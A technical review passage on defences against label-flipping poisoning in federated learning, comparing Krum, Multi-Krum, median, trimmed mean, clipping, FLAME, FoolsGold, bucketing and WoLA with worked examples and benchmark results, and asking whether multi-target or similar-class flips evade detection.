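$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\Delta_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that the right clipping threshold $\tau$ depends on how much honest updates vary, which the server does not know. Clipping also does little against updates of ordinary length, and Rahman and colleagues note that label flipping can produce such updates.

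FLAME is a defence against backdoors. As Rahman and colleagues describe it, the server groups the clients' models into clusters, then clips them and adds random noise. If the flipped updates have ordinary lengths, the defence depends mostly on the clustering, which requires the honest clients to form a recognisable group.

FoolsGold makes the opposite assumption and penalises updates that are too alike. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced it to counter an attacker who controls many fake clients, known as sybils. The server compares clients' contributions by cosine similarity and lowers the learning rate of any client that closely resembles another. It does not need to know how many attackers there are, and the 2018 paper found it effective even when sybils outnumbered honest clients, when a median is useless. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*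 (2023) explains that the rule depends on sybils' updates being much more alike than honest ones. With IID data, honest updates can be very similar too. The rule also misses a lone attacker, because no other client's updates closely match the malicious ones.

### Krum by hand

Suppose seven clients each send a single number as their update, and two of the clients are malicious. Krum scores each update by its squared distances to its 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 nearest neighbours.

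The five honest clients send −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and both attackers send 3. The three nearest neighbours of the honest update 0 are at distances 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so its score, the sum of the squared distances, is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06. The updates −0.1 and 0.1 have the same score. Each attacker has the other at distance 0, but its next two neighbours are the honest updates 0.2 and 0.1, so its score is 0 + 7.84 + 8.41 = 16.25. Krum picks an honest update because it selects the lowest score.

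Now suppose the honest clients send −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, while the attackers still send 3. Each attacker is at distance 0 from the other and distance 1 from the honest updates 2 and 4, so its score is 2. The best honest scores are 6, for the updates 2 and 4, and the update 0 scores 17, so Krum picks an attacker. The attackers' updates and the honest average of 0 are the same as before, and only the spread of the honest updates has changed.

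The second result depends on the number of neighbours. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour, four in total, and this version selects the honest update 2, with a score of 10 against 11. The server would still use 2, although the honest average is 0.

The table applies the other rules to the same numbers. Multi-Krum averages five updates, the trimmed mean drops two values at each end, and centred clipping starts from 0 with a radius of 1. The table omits FLAME and FoolsGold because their results on single numbers would mean little.

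| Rule | Honest updates close together | Honest updates spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Honest average (the ideal) | 0 | 0 |
| Plain average of all seven | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Krum | −0.1, 0 or 0.1 | 3 |
| Multi-Krum | 0 | 2.4 |
| Median | 0.1 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.1 | 1.67 |
| Centred clipping | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Every defence improves on plain averaging when the honest updates are close together, but when they are spread out, plain averaging beats every defence except centred clipping. Multi-Krum keeps both attackers' updates and discards the honest updates −4 and −2, which would have offset them. Centred clipping does well here because its starting guess happens to be the right answer. From a starting guess of 3, it would return 2.57.

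### What do the proofs guarantee?

Krum and Multi-Krum come with proofs of robustness, but the proofs allow for failures like the one above. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure robustness by a coefficient $\kappa^*$. For an aggregation rule $F$, it is the largest possible value of

$$\frac{\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2},$$

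where $S$ is the set of honest clients and $\bar{x}_S$ their average update. The numerator is the squared error of the rule, and the denominator is the spread of the honest updates. A finite coefficient therefore limits the error only in proportion to the spread. If the honest updates lie twice as far apart, the permitted error doubles.

In the second example, Krum's squared error is 9 and the honest spread is 8, a ratio of about 1.1. For seven clients with two attackers, Bareilles and colleagues prove that this ratio is at most about 9.7 (for the version with the extra neighbour), so Krum can choose an attacker and still be well within the limit.

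The limits also loosen quickly as the attackers' share grows. For Multi-Krum with 20 clients and $m=n-f$, the formula in the paper gives an upper limit of about 2.6 with two attackers and about 17 with eight. The lowest coefficient possible for any aggregation rule is $f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.125 with two attackers and 2 with eight. These limits describe the worst case over everything an attacker could send, so they don't predict the effect of a label flip. But because the lower limit applies to every rule, no other way of comparing the same updates would remove the dependence on spread. Bareilles and colleagues also give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although practitioners had favoured it over Krum for years.

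### Five swaps with 40% attackers

Rahman and colleagues have run the most direct test of several of these rules against a multi-target flip. Forty per cent of the clients are malicious, and they all apply the same five mutual label swaps to all their data. In the experiments, 20 clients train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds, and 100 clients train a small network on MNIST for 200 rounds. All clients take part in every round unless the server excludes them. The data are either IID or moderately skewed ($\alpha = 1$), and each experiment uses three random seeds. The server gives Multi-Krum the true number of attackers, which a real server would have to guess.

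The figures below are for CIFAR-10 and come from the current version of the paper. An earlier version describes a different method. Accuracy is the mean over the last ten rounds, with the standard deviation over seeds. FedAvg and the median do not exclude any clients, so they have no detection figures.

| Defence | IID: accuracy | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Skewed: accuracy | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
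|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 42.1 ± 0.1% | – | – | 44.2 ± 0.5% | – | – |
| Median | 62.9 ± 1.4% | – | – | 57.9 ± 4.2% | – | – |
| Multi-Krum | 72.9 ± 0.3% | 100% | 17% | 60.8 ± 15.8% | 75% | 33% |
| FLAME | 71.1 ± 0.4% | 100% | 8% | 56.9 ± 7.7% | 42% | 17% |

With IID data, both Multi-Krum and FLAME find all eight attackers, even though the flip affects every class. With the same flip under moderate skew, Multi-Krum misses two attackers on average and FLAME misses more than four.

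With IID data, Multi-Krum excludes all eight attackers and two of the twelve honest clients. With skewed data, it excludes an average of six attackers and four honest clients. Both add up to ten exclusions, which fits a version that always keeps $n-f-2=10$ updates. Such a version must exclude at least two honest clients, plus one more for each attacker it misses. Under skew, attackers still make up about 20% of the clients Multi-Krum keeps, half their original share, compared with about 32% for FLAME.

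Multi-Krum's mean accuracy of 60.8% is less informative than its standard deviation of 15.8 points. No method in this benchmark gets much above 74% on skewed CIFAR-10. For three runs below that ceiling to have this mean and standard deviation, one must have ended at around 40%, no better than FedAvg, and the other two must have reached at least 65%. Multi-Krum therefore worked fairly well on two divisions of the data and apparently failed on the third, rather than reducing the damage by a steady amount. Someone who deploys it cannot tell in advance which outcome they will get.

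The median is more consistent but does about ten points worse than Multi-Krum, even with IID data. This is probably because eight attackers among 20 clients can pull the median towards the edge of the honest values, and five label swaps do this in every row of the output layer.

In the IID experiment, Multi-Krum separated all the attackers on a ResNet-18, and Rahman and colleagues describe it as comparing full updates. A multi-target flip at this strength is therefore plainly visible without a separate analysis of the output layer. The 0.41° measurement for one pair of classes on the same architecture had seemed to show that a label flip leaves no trace in the whole update. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because five swaps on eight clients disturb the updates much more than one pair on one client.

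On MNIST, Multi-Krum and FLAME find every attacker and reach 98.7%, whether the data are IID or moderately skewed. The median reaches 97.5% on the IID data and 97.6% on the skewed data, while FedAvg stays near 50%. Multi-Krum fails on CIFAR-10 with the same Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ alone does not establish whether a distance-based defence will work. MNIST is also an easier task, with a network about 500 times smaller and five times as many clients, and the benchmark does not separate the effects of these differences.

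Rahman and colleagues did not test Multi-Krum, the median or FLAME under strong skew or on partial flips. They also did not test Krum itself, the trimmed mean, centred clipping or FoolsGold.

### When the defence does more harm than the attack

In the worked example, plain averaging did better than most defences once the honest updates had spread out. Peng and colleagues prove a version of this result for label poisoning and test it on a multi-target flip.

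The argument compares $\xi$, the furthest that any honest client's gradient lies from the honest average, with $A$, the furthest that any poisoned client's gradient lies from it. Label flipping limits $A$ because no output-layer error can exceed 1, whereas a Byzantine client can make $A$ arbitrarily large. If a share $\delta$ of clients is poisoned, the squared error that remains after long training is of order $\delta^2A^2$ for plain averaging and $\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust rule, where $\rho$ depends on the rule.

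With one attacker among ten clients, $\delta$ is 0.1, and their formula for the trimmed mean of a large network gives $\rho = 1.125$. Plain averaging then has the better bound unless the attacker's gradient can lie more than about 11 times as far from the honest average as the most unusual honest gradient. With IID data, $\xi$ is close to zero, so the trimmed mean has the better bound. The actual errors may be much smaller than these upper bounds.

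In the experiments, one of ten clients replaced each label $b$ with $9-b$, swapping the labels in five pairs. With IID data, the robust rules did better than plain averaging when the model was a linear classifier on MNIST, and all methods did well with neural networks. With moderately skewed CIFAR-10 data, plain averaging was among the best methods, ahead of centred clipping and the trimmed mean. In the most extreme case, where each client held a single class, plain averaging came first and the trimmed mean failed outright.

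The extreme case, where each client holds one class, is weaker evidence about multi-target flips than it seems. The attacker has only one class to relabel, so its five-swap map acts as a single-pair flip. The attacker also holds all the training examples of that class, so no defence could restore the missing labels. A separate experiment on MNIST avoids this problem by varying the skew gradually. Plain averaging was the best method at $\alpha = 0.01$, however many labels the attacker flipped, and at $\alpha = 0.03$ unless it flipped all of them. Both values produce far more skewed data than the usual settings of 0.5 or 1.

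The attackers' share matters as much as the skew. With 40% attackers and $\alpha = 1$, Rahman and colleagues' median beat FedAvg by almost 14 points. Plain averaging is reasonable when attackers are few and clients differ greatly, but a system with many attackers should still have a defence.

Honest updates may not lie close together even when the data are IID. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025) tested Krum and three variants on classifying tweets as positive or negative, with attackers who swapped the two labels, a single swap that covers both classes. All four defences failed with IID data and did worse when the data were skewed. According to the paper, flipped labels move the updates in wrong but believable directions. Random variation may also contribute, since each client trains on small batches. Karimireddy and colleagues describe this effect for batches of one example,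 and note that larger batches remove it when the data are IID but not when clients hold different classes.

### Can the server bring honest updates closer together?

When honest updates are widely spread, a defence can seriously reduce accuracy even with no attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues trained models on MNIST, with some classes more common than others and different classes on different clients. Averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. The models trained with Krum and the median learned only the most common classes, because clients with rare ones looked like outliers. An obvious response is to reduce the spread of honest updates.

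Their remedy is *bucketing*. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups of $s$, and applies Krum or another rule to the averages. Each average mixes several clients' classes, so the expected squared distance between honest groups falls by a factor of $s$. With groups of two, Krum's accuracy in the same experiment rose to 93.3% and the median's to 95.6%. The paper also tests the $9-b$ map, with five attackers among 25 clients. The honest clients hold data sorted by class, while every attacker has access to all classes. This is a hard case for Krum because the attackers should resemble each other more than the honest clients do. Bucketing improved almost all the rules in these tests.

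However, one attacker contaminates its whole group. If the server sorts 20 clients with eight attackers into ten pairs, on average only 3.5 pairs contain no attacker, so most pairs are contaminated. The recommended group size is $n/2f$, rounded down, which here is 1, meaning no bucketing. Bucketing therefore cannot help when attackers exceed a quarter of the clients, as they do in Rahman and colleagues' benchmark.

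*Fixing by Mixing* introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, including itself. It remains usable with more attackers, but the average may include attackers' updates. In the spread-out example with seven clients, it lowers Krum's output only from 3 to 2.4.

Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, instead change how clients train. They observe that a client's gradient is roughly an average of one gradient per class, weighted by the client's share of each class. Their loss function, WoLA, gives all clients the same weights:

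$$\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{(x,y)} \frac{q^y}{p_i^y}\,\ell\big(y,\Phi(x)\big).$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of examples client $i$ holds, $\ell$ is the ordinary loss of the model $\Phi$ on one example, $p_i^y$ is the client's share of label $y$, and $q^y$ is the share of that label the server sets for all clients. If $q^y$ is 10% for dogs, a client with 30% dogs multiplies the loss on each dog by a third, and a client with 2% dogs multiplies it by five. With enough data in every class, honest clients' gradients become nearly equal.

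The experiments use 17 clients and average the results over five attacks and four aggregation rules, including the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. On CIFAR-10 with $\alpha=1$ and four attackers, WoLA cut the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean from 5.73 to 0.78. With six attackers, WoLA raised test accuracy, averaged over training, from 32.2% to 51.9%. Nearest-neighbour mixing alone reached 40.6%, and the two methods together reached 59.1%. Label flipping is only one of the five attacks, so these averages do not measure protection against multi-target flips in particular.

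WoLA should suit that case in principle. A label flipper that follows the training code would weight its false labels in the same way, so attackers that share a label map would form one cluster and the honest majority another. Krum and Multi-Krum could then separate them. FoolsGold would perform worse, though, because WoLA makes honest clients look like sybils.

The method also has drawbacks. It cannot supply a class that a client doesn't have, and large weights on a few examples make the update noisy. On shopping records with 100 classes, $\alpha=0.3$ and two attackers, WoLA was more than six points behind nearest-neighbour mixing. The server also has to choose $q$, and if it asks clients for their label shares, attackers can lie. Erbani and colleagues tested the most distorting lie and found that WoLA usually kept much of its advantage. With eight attackers on CIFAR-10 and $\alpha=1$, however,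 its accuracy fell to 25.6%, compared with 29.2% for nearest-neighbour mixing.

### Does flipping more classes help the attackers hide?

Contrary to a common claim, multi-target flips do not always evade distance-based defences. With all ten classes flipped, Multi-Krum and FLAME found every attacker in three of the four settings tested by Rahman and colleagues. They missed attackers in the fourth, skewed CIFAR-10, but the benchmark has no single-pair run under the same conditions, so those misses cannot be attributed to the number of classes. The experiments by Peng and colleagues and by Karimireddy and colleagues use five swaps and also lack a single-pair comparison. The one-step algebra supports the claim only for an attacker that spreads a fixed number of false labels over more pairs, since fully flipping more pairs lengthens the trace.

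Under label skew, malicious clients could hold different classes. A multi-target map that covers all classes would then make each client flip different labels, which would not happen with a single pair. Their updates would resemble each other less, which should make them harder for FoolsGold to detect but should also deprive them of the close neighbours that give attackers a low Krum score. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. A useful test would compare one, three and five pairs on the same skewed data with the same attackers, first with full flips and then with the total number of false labels held constant.

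## Does flipping between similar classes make an attack harder to detect?

Flipping labels between similar classes, such as dogs and cats, could make an attack more damaging, harder to detect, or both. It could do more damage because the model already confuses some dogs with cats, and false labels may easily make the confusion worse. It could be harder to detect because the client's update may look more like an honest one than if the client had labeled dogs as trucks. Xie and colleagues explain in their survey that label flipping is more likely to succeed when two classes lie close together in feature space, because the model learns the false labels more easily. That is a reason to expect more damage, but a server might still notice the attack.

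Simple algebra supports the claim that flipping between similar classes is harder to detect for mutual swaps, but only partly supports it for one-way flips. Experiments have mostly measured the damage attacks do. Nobody appears to have measured how the detection rate for a multi-target flip changes with the similarity of its classes.

### Measures of similarity

One measure compares *class centres*. Sun, Ochiai and Sakuma (2022), in *Semi-Targeted Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning via Backward Error Analysis*, average the features that a class's images produce just before the output layer, and take the distance between two such averages:

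$$D = \lVert \mu_s - \mu_t \rVert .$$

The averages are the mean activations $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ from the earlier algebra.

Another measure compares the two classes' weight rows in the output layer, $v_s$ and $v_t$. If the rows are nearly the same, the model gives almost any image similar scores for both classes, apart from a constant difference due to the biases.

For a third measure, Tolpegin and colleagues train a model without attackers and count how many test images of class $s$ it labels as class $t$. Unlike a distance, this count can change when the two classes are swapped, since a model may label many dogs as cats but few cats as dogs.

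### Cancellation in mutual swaps

In a one-way flip, the change to the output layer in the first training step depends on the source class, not the target class, so the similarity between the two classes makes no difference.

In a mutual swap, whatever the two class centres have in common cancels, and only their difference remains. Suppose each of the two classes makes up a share $q$ of the client's data, and their mean activations have the same length $m$ and a cosine of $\gamma$. The total shift then has length

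$$\sqrt{2}\,q\,D \;=\; 2qm\sqrt{1-\gamma}.$$

The table gives this length for a client with ten equally common classes, so $q = 0.1$. In the last column, the two classes in each pair have the cosine shown.

| Cosine between the class means | One-way flip | One mutual swap | Five mutual swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141m | 0.200m | 0.447m |
| 0.5 | 0.141m | 0.141m | 0.316m |
| 0.9 | 0.141m | 0.063m | 0.141m |

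A swap leaves a shorter trace than a one-way flip when the cosine is above 0.5, even though it produces twice as many false labels. At 0.9, five swaps leave a trace as long as that of a single one-way flip but produce ten times as many false labels. This is the best theoretical argument that similar classes make a multi-target attack harder to detect.

However, a map that covers every class must also include the pairs left over once similar classes are matched, even if those pairs are dissimilar. If two of the five pairs have a cosine of 0.9 and the other three have a cosine of 0.3, the total shift is $0.303m$. The three dissimilar pairs alone would produce $0.290m$, so the two similar pairs add almost nothing to the shift and don't hide the rest of it. An attack on many classes is therefore about as visible as its least similar pairs would be alone.

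The cancellation also depends on the two classes being equally common on the client. If a client has 2,500 images, including 400 dogs and 100 cats, and the cosine is 0.9, swapping the labels shifts the output layer by $0.177m$, nearly three times as much as with 250 of each. The biases shift too, because the swap changes how many images carry each label. Label skew would therefore make the shift larger for many swaps, but it also makes the honest updates that a server compares them with more varied.

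Similarity may help hide a one-way flip among honest updates. When the model confuses dogs with cats, honest clients' errors also affect the output-layer rows for those two classes. With IID data and a well-trained model, a client's errors on dogs largely cancel against the opposite errors on cats. A client with many dogs and few cats lacks that cancellation, so its honest update moves the same two rows as a flip. The attack changes those rows as much as it would for dissimilar classes, but honest updates vary more there.

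### The signal to earlier layers

Defences such as Multi-Krum compare whole updates, so the layers before the output layer matter as well. Training adjusts them according to how the loss changes with the features $h$. For one example, that gradient is the sum of the output-layer rows, each multiplied by its class's error:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial h} = \sum_c (p_c-y_c)\,v_c .$$

Relabelling an example from $s$ to $t$ raises the error for $s$ by 1 and lowers the error for $t$ by 1, as in the earlier derivation. The signal to the earlier layers therefore changes by exactly

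$$v_s - v_t ,$$

which is small when the two rows are alike. This applies to one-way flips as well as swaps. In a swap, relabelled dogs and relabelled cats also send opposite signals, $v_s-v_t$ and $v_t-v_s$. If dogs and cats activate the earlier layers in much the same way, most of what remains cancels.

It would be easy to conclude that classes with nearby centres leave a small trace everywhere, but nearby centres don't guarantee similar rows. Consider how much the model prefers dog to cat, measured as the dog score minus the cat score. Let $G$ be the average of this preference over dogs minus its average over cats. The biases drop out, which leaves

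$$G = (v_s-v_t)\cdot(\mu_s-\mu_t) \;\le\; \lVert v_s-v_t\rVert \; D .$$

To separate two classes with a given $G$, the model's rows for them must differ by at least $G/D$. Raising the cosine between the class centres from 0 to 0.9 makes the distance $D$ between them about 3.2 times smaller, so the minimum difference between the rows becomes 3.2 times larger. A good model may therefore need quite different rows to tell two very similar classes apart. In the first step, swapping those classes would then leave a small trace in the output layer and a larger one in earlier layers.

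The model is usually less sure about similar classes, which lowers $G$ and allows the rows to be closer. Which effect is larger depends on the model. This would be simple to check, since a server already has the rows and can compute the centres from any small labelled data set, but none of the studies discussed here reports both quantities for the same pairs of classes.

### A shorter trace with less damage

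If similar classes leave a shorter trace, do they also suffer less damage? Shah and Ghosh have a theory that addresses this, though for models that generate images of a requested class. They let $\beta$ be the share of training examples labelled with the target class that really belong to the source class. They measure similarity by the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, written $X$ below, which is zero if the two classes' images have the same distribution and increases as they become easier to tell apart. For small $\beta$, their two main results are

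$$\text{damage} \approx \beta X, \qquad \text{deviation} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2 X .$$

Damage is how much closer the generated target images move to the source class, and deviation is how far they move from the true target class. Both are proportional to $X$, so choosing more similar classes reduces both by the same factor and leaves damage per unit of deviation at $2/\beta$.

Their appendix extends this to flips from several source classes to one target, and shows that mixing sources can reduce the deviation at the same $\beta$ because the average of several classes may be closer to the target than the individual classes are. Shah and Ghosh conclude that mixing preserves the first-order damage and so makes the attack strictly stronger. That doesn't follow from their equations if damage means the average over the source classes, weighted by how much each contributes. For example, if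 two equally used sources each have divergence $X$ and differ from the target in unrelated ways, mixing them halves the deviation but also halves the damage for each source. In general, the ratio of damage to deviation stays at $2/\beta$.

The measurements also fit the theory poorly. In the experiment on handwritten characters, five malicious clients out of 50 raised the estimated deviation from 0.38 to 39.87, while the measure of damage hardly changed. With all 50 clients malicious, the deviation was 82.09. The formula implies a roughly thirtyfold increase between those two attacks, but the measured increase was about twofold. At least on these figures, a weak attack was easier to detect than the theory suggests. The figures need some caution because the deviation drops as the number of attackers rises from five to ten on all three data sets, which is an odd coincidence for separate experiments.

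All three data sets used a single pair of classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, so the experiments test the effect of $\beta$ but not the predicted effect of similarity.

### Which pairs suffer more damage?

Tolpegin and colleagues made the most useful comparison of class pairs in federated classifiers. They divided the training data at random among 50 clients and used five of them in each of 200 rounds. They varied the share of malicious clients from 2% to 50% and averaged ten runs for each setting. For CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, they chose one pair of classes that a model trained without the attack often confused, one that it rarely did and one in between.

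Each experiment was a single-pair, one-way flip. The table gives the fall in recall for the source class, in percentage points.

| Data set | Flip | Confusions without an attack | Recall lost with 30% attackers | Recall lost with 50% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | airplane→bird | 16 | 48.3 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | automobile→truck | 56 | 36.3 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | dog→cat | 200 | 49.5 | 69.2 |
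| Fashion-MNIST | trouser→dress | 18 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | coat→shirt | 51 | 28.7 | 58.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | shirt→T-shirt | 118 | 19.9 | 43.4 |

On CIFAR-10, flipping dog→cat, the most confusable pair, caused the largest loss in only two of the six comparisons that Tolpegin and colleagues count, and airplane→bird did so in the other four. They conclude that confusion in a clean model does not necessarily predict how well an attack will work.

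This conclusion is fair, but the choice of measure favours it. With 40% attackers, recall for dogs fell by 69.2 points to zero, so it could fall no further. Recall for airplanes fell by 73 points, but the model recognised airplanes better to begin with. In runs with no attacker in the last round, recall was about 82% for airplanes and 73% for dogs. In a separate table for the default 10% of attackers, the three CIFAR-10 flips all caused losses of between 6.1 and 6.3 points. So the experiment gives little sign that similarity matters much either way, and with three pairs per data set it could easily miss a moderate effect.

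Sun and colleagues found a much larger effect when the target was the class with the nearest centre. They used 100 clients with IID data and selected ten per round. They measured attack success as the share of source-class test images that receive the target label. With one malicious client, the nearest-class attack had an average success rate of 0.515 over MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, compared with 0.185 for an otherwise comparable attack averaged over different target classes and 0.140 for plain label flipping. They describe the gain over 0.185 as an increase of 1.8 times, meaning the rate was about 2.8 times as high. With ten malicious clients, the gap between the first two attacks narrowed, with rates of 0.847 and 0.685.

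These results contradict those of Tolpegin and colleagues less directly than they seem to. The success rate counts only misclassifications into the chosen wrong label, and it includes mistakes that a clean model would also make, which are likely to be more common when the target is a nearby class. Each rate is the highest over 50 rounds, and each data set has only one source class. The attack also rescaled its update, which makes it model poisoning as well as label flipping.

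The gain also depended heavily on how Sun and colleagues estimated similarity. When they estimated it from the shared model's gradients, without data from the other classes, the success rate with one malicious client was 0.553 on MNIST and 0.494 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.037 on Fashion-MNIST, where plain label flipping had reached 0.148. So a pair of classes that looks similar by one measure may still be a poor target.

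A more recent experiment gives evidence to the contrary. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, study a system in which each client trains only the first layers of a network and the server trains the rest. Their "distance-based" attack picks the label of the image farthest from a source image, measured pixel by pixel. The attack by Sun and colleagues has a similar description but does the opposite. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla compare their attack with an ordinary targeted flip on MNIST and on electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings of five types of heartbeat, and they test two ways of dividing each network between the clients and the server.

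| Data and network division | No attack | Ordinary targeted flip | Flip to a distant class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first division | 96.46% | 91.35% | 90.77% |
| MNIST, second division | 96.54% | 90.58% | 88.56% |
| ECG, first division | 88.87% | 83.19% | 76.67% |
| ECG, second division | 88.89% | 82.62% | 75.46% |

These are overall accuracies with 40% malicious clients. The distant label lowered accuracy more than the ordinary flip each time, by about seven points on the heartbeats and two or less on the digits. But the ordinary flip changed the class that the model recognised best to the one it recognised second best, so the comparison is between a distant class and one of unknown similarity. Pixel distance to a single image is also a rough guide to how a network represents a whole class. The description doesn't make clear whether all examples of the source class received the same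 false label. If the labels varied, this was a different attack from flipping between a fixed pair of classes.

Both results may still be right. The model adopts a nearby target more easily, while a distant one may disturb features used to recognize other classes, as the $v_s-v_t$ term suggests. This fits Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results with one malicious client, where accuracy on the other nine classes was 71% for the nearest target and 60% for the average over targets. The evidence is only suggestive, because they don't report accuracy without an attack, and the same nine-class accuracy was 59% when they chose the target from gradients. If the pattern is real, flipping between similar classes would help an attacker avoid detection by a server that monitors overall accuracy. This advantage would be separate from having a less conspicuous update.

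Experiments on accidental labelling errors are closer in form to a multi-target flip because they change the labels of several classes at once. *FedNoisy* (2023), a benchmark for such errors, compares asymmetric noise, which mislabels examples as particular wrong classes, with symmetric noise, which spreads errors evenly. Asymmetric noise is known to be harder to learn from in centralised training, but symmetric noise was harder in federated training with uneven class mixes, even at low noise levels. The benchmark measures accuracy and includes no attackers to detect, but its results suggest that a ranking of flip maps from IID data may not hold under label skew.

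### What have detection experiments shown?

Sun and colleagues argue that a badly chosen target makes poisoned parameters easier to discover, but report no detection rate. Their attack scales each update to the usual length of an honest one, so a server that checks only length would miss the attack whichever classes it flipped. They leave tests against Byzantine-robust aggregation to future work. Tolpegin and colleagues separate malicious from honest updates in their plots, but the plots vary the share of attackers, not the pair of classes. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla suggest anomaly detection and clustering but test neither.

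Some experiments show that a defence can detect flips between similar classes. The ResNet-18 measurement in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* used cats and dogs, the most confusable of Tolpegin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 pairs, and the flip nearly tripled the length of the update to those two classes' output-layer rows. This agrees with the algebra for one-way flips, where similarity doesn't shorten the output-layer trace. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) tests its defence on MNIST clients that label 1s as 7s, two digits of similar shape. On non-IID data, the defence wrongly flagged 2.5% of honest clients and reached an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 would mean that it flagged every attacker and nobody else. Each experiment tested only one pair, with no dissimilar pair for comparison. They rule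 out the claim that similarity makes a flip undetectable, but it could still make detection somewhat harder.

For multi-target flips, the best detection figures come from Rahman and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 map pairs cats with birds, dogs with deer and trucks with ships. Neither this map nor Peng and colleagues' $9-b$ map swaps cats with dogs or automobiles with trucks, where cancellation might be strongest. Multi-Krum and FLAME found every attacker on IID data, but they might miss some if the map paired similar classes. Class similarity also can't explain their failures under label skew.

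Similarity could also weaken evidence that doesn't come from updates. Shah and Ghosh scored generated CIFAR-10 images by their distance from real ones. Five of the 50 clients labelled cats as dogs and gave those examples five times the usual weight. The score for all classes together barely moved, from 52.6 to 52.9, but the score for images requested as dogs rose from 58.4 to 84.1. They argue that a defender who doesn't know the attacked pair would have to monitor all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. But the score that exposed the flip needs only the target class, so ten scores would cover every pair.

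Client reports are more directly affected. Rahman and colleagues derive what happens if a client honestly reports how often the shared model agrees with its flipped labels. For dogs relabelled as cats, the model agrees only when it mistakes a dog for a cat, but the server's expected rate is the model's accuracy on real cats. If the model recognises 70% of cats and, like Tolpegin and colleagues' clean model, calls 20% of dogs cats, the client's reported accuracy on those examples is 50 points below the expected rate. For airplanes relabelled as birds, the gap would be 68 points if the model recognised 70% of birds and called 1.6% of airplanes birds. Even for dogs and cats, the most confusable of these pairs, most of the signal remains at first, but the gap narrows if the attack succeeds and the model starts calling more dogs cats.

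## How much accuracy is lost on the attacked classes and on the others?

With a single source–target pair, nearly all the lost accuracy is in the source class. Recall for the target class tends to rise slightly, and the combined recall of the other classes barely changes. Flipping several pairs might harm the unattacked classes more, but no published multi-target experiment appears to report recall separately for attacked and unattacked classes. The most detailed multi-target results, from Rahman and colleagues, are for an attack on all ten classes.

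### Recall after a single-pair flip

Tolpegin and colleagues measured changes in recall on IID data, with 10% of clients malicious by default. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Data set | Flip | Source class | Target class | Sum over the other eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | airplane→bird | −6.28 | +1.58 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | automobile→truck | −6.22 | +2.28 | 0.16 |
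| CIFAR-10 | dog→cat | −6.12 | +3.00 | 0.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST | trouser→dress | −2.23 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | coat→shirt | −9.96 | +2.40 | 0.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST | shirt→T-shirt | −8.87 | +2.59 | 0.20 |

The change in overall accuracy is a tenth of the total in each row, so overall accuracy fell by only 0.75 points when coats lost about ten points of recall.

The last column almost certainly adds gains to losses, so its small totals don't rule out sizeable changes in individual classes. If deer gained 5 points and frogs lost 4.9, the column would show 0.1. If the column instead summed absolute changes, the 0.01 for trouser→dress would amount to a single image across eight classes and ten runs, given 1,000 test images per class. Random variation in training would produce more than that.

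In a stronger attack, with 40% of participants flipping dogs to cats, overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, although recall on dogs fell by 69 points. The drop in accuracy equals 39 points of recall summed over the ten classes, so the other nine classes must have gained about 30 points between them. This makes sense if the model hardly ever labels an image as a dog any more, because it then stops mistaking cats and deer for dogs. Cats probably account for most of the gain, but Tolpegin and colleagues don't break the gain down by class.

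The gain in recall for the target class doesn't mean the model recognises it better, because precision may have fallen. *Precision* is the share of images given a label that really belong to that class. Suppose a clean model labels 600 of 1,000 cats correctly, and also calls 200 dogs and 200 other images cats. Its recall and precision for cats are both 60%. If, after the attack, it labels 750 cats correctly but calls 700 dogs and the same 200 other images cats, recall rises to 75% while precision falls to 45%. Someone who relies on the label "cat" is then worse off. Tolpegin and colleagues report no precision figures, so the size of this effect in their experiments is unknown.

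The accuracy lost on attacked classes also depends on who takes part in the last round. Final recall for coats was 51.5% when at least one attacker took part in that round and 89.6% when none did. With five attackers among 50 clients and five clients per round, at least one attacker takes part in about 42% of rounds. An average loss over several runs can therefore combine models that the attack has just damaged with models that have mostly recovered. When attackers took part only before round 75 of 200, recall for the source class usually returned to its normal level by the end.

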